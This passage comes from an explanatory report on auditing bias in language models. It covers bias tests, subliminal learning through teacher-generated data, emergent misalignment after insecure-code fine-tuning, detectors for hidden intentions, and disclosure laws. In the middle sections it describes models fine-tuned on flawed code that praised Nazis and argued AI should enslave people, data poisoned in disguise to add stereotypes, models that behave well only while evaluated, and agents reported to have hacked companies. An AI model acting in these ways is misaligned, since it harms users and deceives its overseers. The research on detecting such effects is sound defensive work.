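δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μ_j) / σ_j.

Here μ_j is the average for that sentence and σ_j is the standard deviation. Averaging δ over all sentences gives the entity's bias score.

The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, Western and wealthier countries over those of the Global South, and Western companies over others. They were also biased against defence and pharmaceutical firms. Larger models were more biased, while instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced bias. GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences, but this probably matters little, because in pretrained Llama 3 70B, bias scores from artificial sentences correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with scores from real news articles,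 tweets and other texts.

The scores show the direction of a bias better than its practical importance. Suppose "credible" has a value of 1 and "not credible" a value of −1, and a model gives "credible" a probability of 10% for Sweden and 4% for Algeria. Then s is −0.80 for Sweden and −0.92 for Algeria. If the mean of s across countries is −0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.04, δ is 2 for Sweden and −1 for Algeria. This is a large difference, even though the model correctly classifies both as not credible.

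Dividing by σ_j also affects comparisons between models. If post-training halved the effect of every name, σ_j would halve too, and the scores would not change. Comparing the scores therefore measures how consistently a name shifts the answer across sentences, rather than how much.

The results on size also differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues, who found less prejudice in larger models when the prompt named the group. The two tests measure different things. Asking a model to describe African Americans calls for a statement about a group, which post-training teaches models to make carefully. Classifying a sentence about Algeria looks like a routine task, so the model may be more likely to rely on what it has learned about the country. An auditor could conclude that larger models are fairer or less fair, depending on whether they tested only direct questions or only classification.

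Researchers could have predicted some of these results from a corpus audit. Open corpora contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so a preference for left-wing politicians is unsurprising. But prompting in Chinese or Russian did not remove the preference for Western countries, though a reader might have expected it to bring out the views of Chinese or Russian sources.

### Lower scores and untested questions

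The entity study shows that the number of queries no longer limits behavioural tests much. Choosing the questions is harder. The researchers picked the 12 tasks largely from lists that GPT-5.1 suggested, and none concerns a user who is alone with a stranger. Dialect prejudice went unnoticed for a similar reason. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers commonly tested for overt racism but not covert racism, so their results improved while the dialect prejudice remained.

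A lower score on the same test can also mislead. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave ten open models 362 English test items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and machine translations of them into seven other languages. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two continuations, the item's stereotype score is

e^ℓ₊ / (e^ℓ₊ + e^ℓ₋),

which is 0.5 when the model has no preference.

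| Language | Average stereotype score | Items on which the stereotype won |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% |

Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by about 0.008, so the drop in Spanish could be noise. The drops in Hindi and Swahili are clearly larger than that, which might suggest that the models are fairer in those languages.

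The models still had preferences on individual items in other languages. Their scores were about as far from 0.5 as in English, but varied differently from item to item. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording and only 0.23 with its score after translation. When Kumar reworded items within Hindi, the correlation was 0.84, so the Hindi preferences were stable. Opposite preferences can cancel out in an average, as they did for one of the reward models described earlier.

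Kumar cannot rule out that the models were reacting to shared quirks of wording rather than to stereotypes, so this does not prove that they are equally biased in Hindi. But it does mean that the average alone cannot show that they are less biased. A developer who removed some training data and saw a model's average fall would face the same uncertainty and need to check the individual items.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. With about 360 items, Kumar's test detected an artificial shift of 0.02 in only 19% of trials and a shift of 0.04 in 70%. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items. Kumar also describes three common programming errors in such tests that erase signs of bias without any warning. When he put them back into his own program, every difference between languages looked like noise. Nothing in the scores would have suggested a mistake, so the test's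 code is also worth auditing.

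## Training text that looks harmless and still changes a model's preferences

A behavioural test can reveal a prejudice that nobody noticed in the training data. In some recent experiments, the training text had no apparent connection to the preference that the model learned from it, so a reader would have noticed almost nothing. The text came from a teacher, a model that generates training data for another model, the student. Developers often train models this way, for instance to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one.

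Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt saying that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned (further trained) a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers generated without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

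### Faithful paraphrases from a biased teacher

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary English, which developers are more likely to train chatbots on than lists of random numbers. They started with 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, none of which concerned animals. A teacher model with a system prompt to love a particular animal then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times, under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. The teacher and student models were both GPT-4.1 nano.

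A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases that contained words related to the animal. As a check, a third model scored samples of the accepted paraphrases from the dolphin and eagle experiments and rejected only about 2%.

The most important control was a student trained on paraphrases that a teacher with no system prompt wrote of the same sentences. Any difference between the two students should therefore come from the biased teacher's preference, not from the sentences or the training procedure. Each student answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. The table shows how many percentage points more often the biased teacher's student named that teacher's preferred animal than the control student did.

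| Animal | Trained on unrelated sentences | p-value | Trained on sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | below 0.001 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | below 0.001 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | 0.131 | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | 0.002 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | 0.026 | Not tested |

For the last column, the biased teacher paraphrased insults, such as a sentence that calls dolphins "vicious bullies". The student still named dolphins more often. After training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults, the student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could easily be chance. Repeated mentions of dolphins therefore can't explain the result. The biased teacher also softened few of the insults. Among the paraphrases that the third model had flagged, the researchers found seven softened or reversed statements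 about dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted sample.

An auditor who read the hostile sentences would probably have predicted that the student would like dolphins less, but it liked them more. The cause was in the choice of words, but the researchers could not find it by comparing the two teachers' vocabularies. They found only trivial differences, such as "wave" appearing five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's.

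The experiment has important limits. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the same model served as teacher and student. The p-values account for variation between questions but not between training runs, because each condition had only one student. The dolphin result is probably too large to be an accident of one run, but the elephant and wolf results may not be. No human raters checked the paraphrases systematically.

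*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately disguised training data can increase stereotyped answers about race, religion, gender and class. This is more direct evidence about racism than a model's preference for dolphins.

### How numbers can carry a preference

The most developed explanation is that a model uses the same weights for unrelated tasks. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its score for naming owls is u, and the number it writes after a certain sequence is u + v. Someone turns this model into a teacher that favours owls by raising u to 0.1, which also raises the number it writes to 0.1.

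A student that starts from the same weights now learns to copy the teacher's number. Because u and v affect the number equally, training raises both at the same rate until each reaches 0.05. The student's owl score rises to half of the teacher's, although the student trained only on a number. A different student model, in which the number depended only on v, could have copied the teacher without changing its owl score.

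Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights after one very small training step, and Δ_S the change in the student's weights after one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. If both started from the same weights, then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0,

whatever text the student trains on. The student never moves away from the teacher's new preference, and nearly always moves towards it. For a student that minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the reason is fairly simple. Its step is proportional to JᵀJΔ_T, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight, so the product above is proportional to ‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative.

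The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect after thousands of steps on text sampled from the teacher, but it correctly suggests that the starting weights matter. In the number experiments, students reliably picked up preferences from teachers of the same model type and usually not from others. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which influenced each other and reportedly started from the same weights. When the researchers put the teacher's numbers into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, its preferences did not change.

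The connections between owls and particular numbers may have no meaning that a reader could discover. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that most such connections are accidental, unlike a link between cats and nine, which could come from the saying that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the transfer of animal preferences depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This is suggestive evidence from two small models, and they acknowledge that noise may not be what drives the effect in ordinary models.

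If the connections are accidental, the strength of the effect should vary unpredictably, and it does. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds subliminal learning in eight more tasks. In one of them, summarisation, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

### Whether the effect depends on one training method

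Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how general the effect is in a paper titled *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular method of fine-tuning that needs less memory. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width (the "rank"), and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

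Nief and colleagues trained open models on number sequences and found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, they fine-tuned a Qwen model, using its standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt but only 12.9% without it. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

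Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the LoRA result differently. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat in 87% of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

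The claim that the effect exists only with LoRA is therefore wrong, although full fine-tuning needs far more data. Feng and colleagues reported each setting at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. They also kept the model's standard system prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't rebut the claim that the effect is fragile. It is unclear exactly how the dispute applies to the paraphrase experiment, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method.

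The dispute means that a dataset may not have a fixed effect for an auditor to find. The same numbers can be nearly harmless in one training run and completely change a student model's answers in another. An auditor can read the rank and the learning rate in the training code, but researchers who had all of this information still had to train the models to learn what would happen.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

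Training text can also have an obvious fault that seems unrelated to the resulting prejudice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

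The fine-tuned GPT-4o also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended violence, argued that artificial intelligence should enslave people, and expressed admiration for Nazis, though none of the training examples concerned race or politics. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to its developers' intentions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

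The controls make it unlikely that fine-tuning on code was itself the problem. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. Because the two insecure datasets contained identical code, an auditor who examined only the code could not have told which one would make a model hostile.

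Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer. Giving a beginner dangerous code without a warning is malicious, and training on such answers may make the model more likely to write as a malicious character in general, including one who admires Nazis.

Experiments on the model's internal activity support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of activation patterns that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good causal evidence that the patterns contribute to misalignment, and it suggests that the hostility comes partly from pretraining. The insecure code would then be triggering tendencies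 the model already had, as the instructions in Grok's prompt may have done.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Other researchers had reported that a little further training quickly reverses it, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues accounted for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested.

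A security specialist who read the 6,000 examples would easily have found the flaws, and the dataset in which users asked for insecure code suggests one way to correct the problem. A reader could also have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but its hostility surprised even the researchers. Auditors now know to worry about this kind of data, but they would still have trouble predicting how often a given model will produce hostile answers, or on what subjects.

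The two effects can also combine. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code as a teacher and had it write number sequences. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the rest. Almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. An auditor of the student's data would have seen only numbers, because the insecure code was in the teacher's training data.

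### Finding a hidden bias in a whole dataset

Defenders of data audits can reasonably reply that these results count against reading documents one at a time, and that better methods can detect more. A program that averages thousands of answers may detect a tendency too weak to notice in any single one.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They examined datasets of ordinary questions and answers, each of which moves a model towards one of five subjects, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, without naming it. For a dataset D, they calculated

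Φ(D) = average of [φ(a) − φ̄(q)],

where φ(a) is the embedding of an answer and φ̄(q) is the average embedding of answers that unbiased models gave to the same question. The subtraction removes what the question itself contributes. They then listed the 20 terms, from a vocabulary of several hundred, whose embeddings were closest to the result, and checked whether any of them related to the hidden subject.

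| Source of the comparison answers | Hidden subject found | Each wrong subject flagged | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model that wrote the dataset, without the bias | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Other models, because the source is unknown | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |

The Matthews correlation combines both kinds of error into one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each dataset had one true subject and four wrong ones, so these rates mean that about 78% of flagged subjects were correct when the source was known, and about 56% when it was not.

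This result is impressive for a method that is inexpensive to run and needs no access to a model's weights, but the method is easier to use for confirming a suspected bias than for finding an unsuspected one. It always returns 20 terms, even for a clean dataset, and someone has to decide whether they mean anything. With a larger vocabulary, the terms for one Catholicism dataset included "compassion", "dignity" and "religion", which suggest a subject but not a particular church. The method also can't distinguish text that favours a group from text that opposes it, which is a serious drawback in an audit for prejudice. Every dataset in the test was biased throughout, whereas a real one might be biased only in part.

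The method relies on traces of meaning. Feng and colleagues report that datasets of this type retain such traces, and that people and language models can often identify them by reading. Number sequences may have none, if Hadley and Gultepe are right that the connections are accidental. Nobody has yet tried the method on the dolphin paraphrases, which would be an interesting test because Gisler and colleagues strictly controlled their meaning.

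Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a pretrained model to compare two explanations of a text. To test whether an owl-loving or a train-loving assistant wrote a sequence x, Amram put a short description of each assistant before it and calculated

log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B).

A positive result favours the first explanation. Amram reports the chance that this score ranks a randomly chosen text from the first assistant above one from the second, so guessing would give 0.5. A single number sequence gave 0.62, which is weak evidence. Adding up the scores of 30 sequences raised the figure to 0.96, roughly what one would expect if each sequence contributed a little independent evidence. GPT-4.1 reached only 0.68 when Amram asked it directly which assistant had written the numbers.

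The method also worked on ordinary advice from an assistant whose system prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user while acting helpfully. Amram removed suspicious-looking answers and compared batches of 30 with answers from an assistant without that prompt. The pretrained model scored 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, no better than guessing. A pretrained model from another family detected the signal nearly as well, so at least some of the signal was not specific to one model's weights.

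However, an auditor has to supply the descriptions. Someone who suspected prejudice against Algerians could test for it, but the method wouldn't reveal it to someone who hadn't thought to check. The method also failed on number sequences when Amram compared the secret desire to harm with a secret desire for friendship.

### Predicting what data will teach

A developer would prefer to know the effect of a dataset before training on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to estimate this from a model's internal activity, an approach related to the earlier work on Olmo 3's preference data. They run the untrained dataset through the model and average its activations into a single vector h for each layer. Then they ask the model a question, such as which animal is its favourite, and add the vector to its activations a while it answers:

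ã = a + αh.

The number α controls the strength of the addition. If the data contains a hidden bias towards pandas, the model should name pandas more often, even though no weights have changed. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
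| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses a very large change, and the one for New York gets the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values for α and kept the best result, so even the good predictions were not entirely made in advance. Still, neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data detected anything in any of the four cases, and the method took roughly a fifth of the computing time of actual training. The method could help auditors decide which datasets to test more thoroughly, but a reassuring prediction would not be enough to approve a dataset.

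Hadley and Gultepe had less success with number sequences. They found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal in the model's average activations. The model's gradients, which indicate how training would change it, pointed weakly to the right animal in some cases, but only when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations directly. They found no signal when they had used a system prompt, as in the original owl experiment. The partial success also depended on knowing which animals to check.

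The signal may be easier to find after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that identifies the hidden preference in nearly every case from the weights of a single trained student. Some of these preferences had not appeared in the images generated with the student's help, so a test of those images would have missed them. Because the method audits the model rather than its data, the developer has to pay for the training before the audit can begin.

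### Records of which model wrote the text

Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where the text came from may reveal a preference that inspecting the text misses. In their experiment, a record of the teacher's system prompt would have been enough, because the prompt contained a declaration of love for dolphins. Without the prompt, an auditor could have asked the teacher to name its favourite animal.

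Cloud and colleagues likewise want safety evaluations to cover the origins of both models and data. A useful record would identify the model that wrote each document, the exact version of its weights, its instructions, and its training data. With such a record, an auditor could have traced the harmless-looking numbers back to the insecure-code teacher, and from there to the programming examples it was trained on.

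The record would also help an auditor decide where to look first. Since students pick up preferences most reliably from teachers with the same starting weights, the auditor should start with text from earlier versions of the same model. Text from an unrelated model is probably safer, but it can still carry a bias through its meaning. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models even with number sequences.

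The problem is fairly simple to correct if the developer can tell from the record which teacher caused it. The developer can have an unbiased model rewrite the text, then retrain the student from a checkpoint saved before it was trained on the original. This should work because, in the dolphin experiment, neutral paraphrases of the same sentences caused no clear shift in preference.

But a record only shows the auditor which model to test, and the test can miss a prejudice that nobody thinks to ask about, as happened with dialect. Cloud and colleagues add that some models behave well only while someone is evaluating them. Records are also impractical for much of the web, where people publish chatbot text without saying which model wrote it or what instructions it had.

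## Laws that open code and training data to inspection

Records of where training text came from help an outside auditor only if the developer hands them over, and few developers do that unless the law requires it. The most direct attempt to require disclosure of source code by law was a bill that James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced in August 2017. It covered algorithms that city agencies use to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would have had to publish each system's source code and let members of the public submit data to the system and see the result. That December the council passed a much weaker version, which only set up a task force to make recommendations.

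The bill's provision about submitting data was probably its more useful half, since reporters in Rotterdam learned much more from running the model than from reading its list of variables. The bill did not cover training data at all. More recent rules focus on data and documentation, and mostly allow only officials to inspect source code.

| Rule | What someone can read | Who can read it | What must follow |
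|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Training and test data; source code as a last resort | The developer and national authorities | The developer must address likely biases |
| EU, summary for general-purpose models | Main datasets and websites, broad size ranges | Anyone | Fines if the summary is missing or faulty |
| EU, evaluation of general-purpose models | Source code, weights, hosting servers | The European Commission and its experts | Corrections, fines or withdrawal if the developer broke a rule |
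| China, public generative AI services | Random samples of the corpus | The developer, and potentially authorities or outside assessors | The developer must drop sources with over 5% unacceptable content |
| US, federal purchases | Documentation; on request, system prompts and bias test results | The purchasing agency | The agency can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation |
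| California, generative AI | A summary of the datasets | Anyone | No duty to correct bias |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many that help decide about jobs, public benefits or policing. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, harm fundamental rights or affect people's health and safety. They must take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

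Such an examination should have caught one of Rotterdam's problems, since only 52 of its 12,707 training records concerned people under 27. It might not have caught the bias in Amsterdam's model, which was still biased in the live pilot after the city had reweighted its data. Article 9 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires developers to test high-risk systems before release, against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. This makes it harder for them to see the results first and then choose whichever error rate makes the system look fair.

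*Article 74*, also in the European Commission's text, gives national authorities full access to the documentation and datasets their work requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after audits and tests based on the data and documentation have not settled the matter. This order is sensible for a trained model, because the same training code can produce a fair or a biased model. It works less well when the fault is in the surrounding program, because inspectors would examine that code last.

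The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which explains that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up supervision. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

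The Omnibus also makes some bias tests easier to run lawfully. To check whether a system treats ethnic or religious groups differently, a tester usually needs to know who belongs to which group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such information. The Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to developers and users of other AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

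The old safeguards still apply. Testers may use sensitive data only if nothing else would work, including synthetic or anonymised data. They may not let other parties see it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules protect the people the data describes, but they mean that outside auditors will often have to ask the developer to run their tests, as the journalists in Amsterdam did.

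### What the public can read

Article 10 does not cover ordinary chatbots, but developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including user data and text written by AI models. They must list only the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of content. They report the size of the data as one of three very broad ranges and do not have to disclose the exact mix.

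The Commission hopes that companies building products on a model will use the summary of its training data to judge how diverse the data is and to prevent discrimination. A company developing a hiring tool, which is a high-risk system, could count the left-leaning and right-leaning news sites in the summary's list of websites, as Ceron and colleagues did, and learn roughly which way the news in the corpus leans. But it couldn't learn that a word list had removed 42% of pages classified as African American English, because the summary doesn't count rejected text by dialect. The summary will not be enough if the law expects this company to examine the pretraining data properly.

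The summary would also omit some other causes of bias. Its mandatory parts don't cover text that a system retrieves while answering, such as the jokes from which Grok 4 took its surname. If training text was written by general-purpose AI models, developers have to name the models that are on the market and describe those that aren't, but they don't have to publish the system prompts they used. In the dolphin experiment, the summary would have named an ordinary OpenAI model without mentioning dolphins.

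The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss makers of Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. More may have appeared since then, because the Commission could not fine anyone over a missing summary until August 2026.

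Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 criteria. Apertus got 92.9% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33.3%. Microsoft had answered one question about its data sources by writing only that it follows the law on personal information. However, the scores mostly reflect how well a developer filled in the form, so a good score does not mean that a reader could find a bias. Bria, which trained its model on licensed data, scored 87% even though the template asks for rather little about such data.

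Since January 2026, California's training data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and any cleaning or processing. They must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law does not require anyone to examine the data for bias.

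### What EU officials can demand

European officials can see far more than the public. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* of the same text lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly if that information is not enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk.

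Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials carrying out such an evaluation may request the source code, the weights and access to the servers that host the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. This would let them run most of the tests that Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to run. The regulation's list does not mention training data, but employee-level access could include it, and the Commission could also request it as information.

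The European Commission's powers to inspect AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that in October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, which is a matter of security rather than bias.

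It's less clear what the Commission could enforce against a biased chatbot. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, but it sets no equivalent duty for general-purpose models. Officials could treat widespread racist answers as a systemic risk, because the Act's preamble lists discriminatory content and harmful bias as examples. But the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply only to the most advanced models. With a less advanced model, the Commission may be able to read nearly everything behind a chatbot but still struggle to show that its developer broke a rule.

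### China's sample of 4,000 items

China's rules go further than the others in requiring developers to check the text itself. The rules appear in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer must check again after collecting the data.

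The standard's list of unacceptable content includes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. It also includes content that harms the national image or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard on training data as *Cybersecurity Technology*. The translation comes with a note that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A corpus could therefore fail because of its political content even if it contained no prejudice.

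For the corpus as a whole, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. They then use keyword lists and classifiers to check at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% must pass. These figures come from an appendix marked "for Reference", so they may not be strictly binding. According to a warning in the English translation, it is also unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures.

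The manual check works well for faults that are common. With 4,000 items, a corpus passes if no more than 160 are unacceptable. If the inspectors make no mistakes, the chance of passing depends on the true share of unacceptable items as follows:

| Unacceptable share of the corpus | Chance of passing the manual check |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

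The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as the sample is random, so 4,000 is a reasonable sample size. But the threshold is generous, since a corpus of one billion documents could contain 30 million unacceptable ones and almost certainly pass. In the BabyLM experiment, toxic or hateful sentences made up only 3.4% of the corpus, and removing them reduced the model's stereotypes. Inspectors who agreed with that study's labels would pass such a corpus about 98% of the time, although the stricter threshold for classifiers should reject it.

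Rare documents are a different problem. If k of the N documents in a corpus are harmful, the chance of drawing at least one of them in n random draws is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

If 250 of one billion documents are harmful, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including even one. The inspectors would need to sample about 12 million documents for a 95% chance. At a minute per document, reading them would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. Finding a single harmful document would also not change the result, because the standard allows 4%.

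The automated check covers much more text. Ten percent of this corpus would include about 25 of the 250 documents, but a keyword list or classifier would have to recognise them, and 25 failures in 100 million would barely change the pass rate. The check is also circular if the developer has already used the same classifier to remove everything it flags, because nearly all the remaining text will pass, however much the classifier missed.

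A few hundred documents may have no effect in a corpus of a billion, but they can matter in post-training, where the datasets are much smaller. Graham and colleagues shifted a model's political views with 200 slanted answers to economics questions. If these were part of a post-training set of 200,000 examples, a sample of 4,000 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. But an inspector would probably pass it, because it would read like a dry answer about economics. A larger sample wouldn't help the inspector recognize the slant, or detect unequal treatment of dialects, which may not be visible in any single document.

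The corpus checks also count only the text that remains after filtering, so an inspector following this procedure would never see what was removed. A developer can pass more easily by filtering aggressively, but the audits of C4 found that blunt filters remove harmless text about minorities along with the abuse.

Besides the corpus checks, the standard's appendix calls for at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each kind of discrimination, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, some of them about ethnicity and gender, which discourages them from blocking these subjects. But the pass rate depends only on whether each individual answer is acceptable, so a model that gave polite but different answers about two nationalities could still do well.

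### Federal contracts in the United States

The American federal rules apply to the language models the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two principles, that these models should be truthful and that they should be ideologically neutral. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance for applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

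Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, summary documents (model, system or data cards), resources for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask about training activities, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where possible. Neither list includes the source code or the training corpus.

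The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so an audit would need evidence of intent to show a violation. An instruction in the system prompt to favour one party would be good evidence, and agencies can ask to see that prompt. A bias that the model picked up from ordinary web text would be much harder to call intentional, even if it affected the answers more. The exception for judgments that users can readily see might also allow a slanted instruction if the developer published it.

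Under OMB's guidance, contracts should allow an agency to terminate them if the seller refuses to correct a violation of the requirements, but the guidance does not specify how to correct one. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

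### Matching the disclosed material to the deployed model

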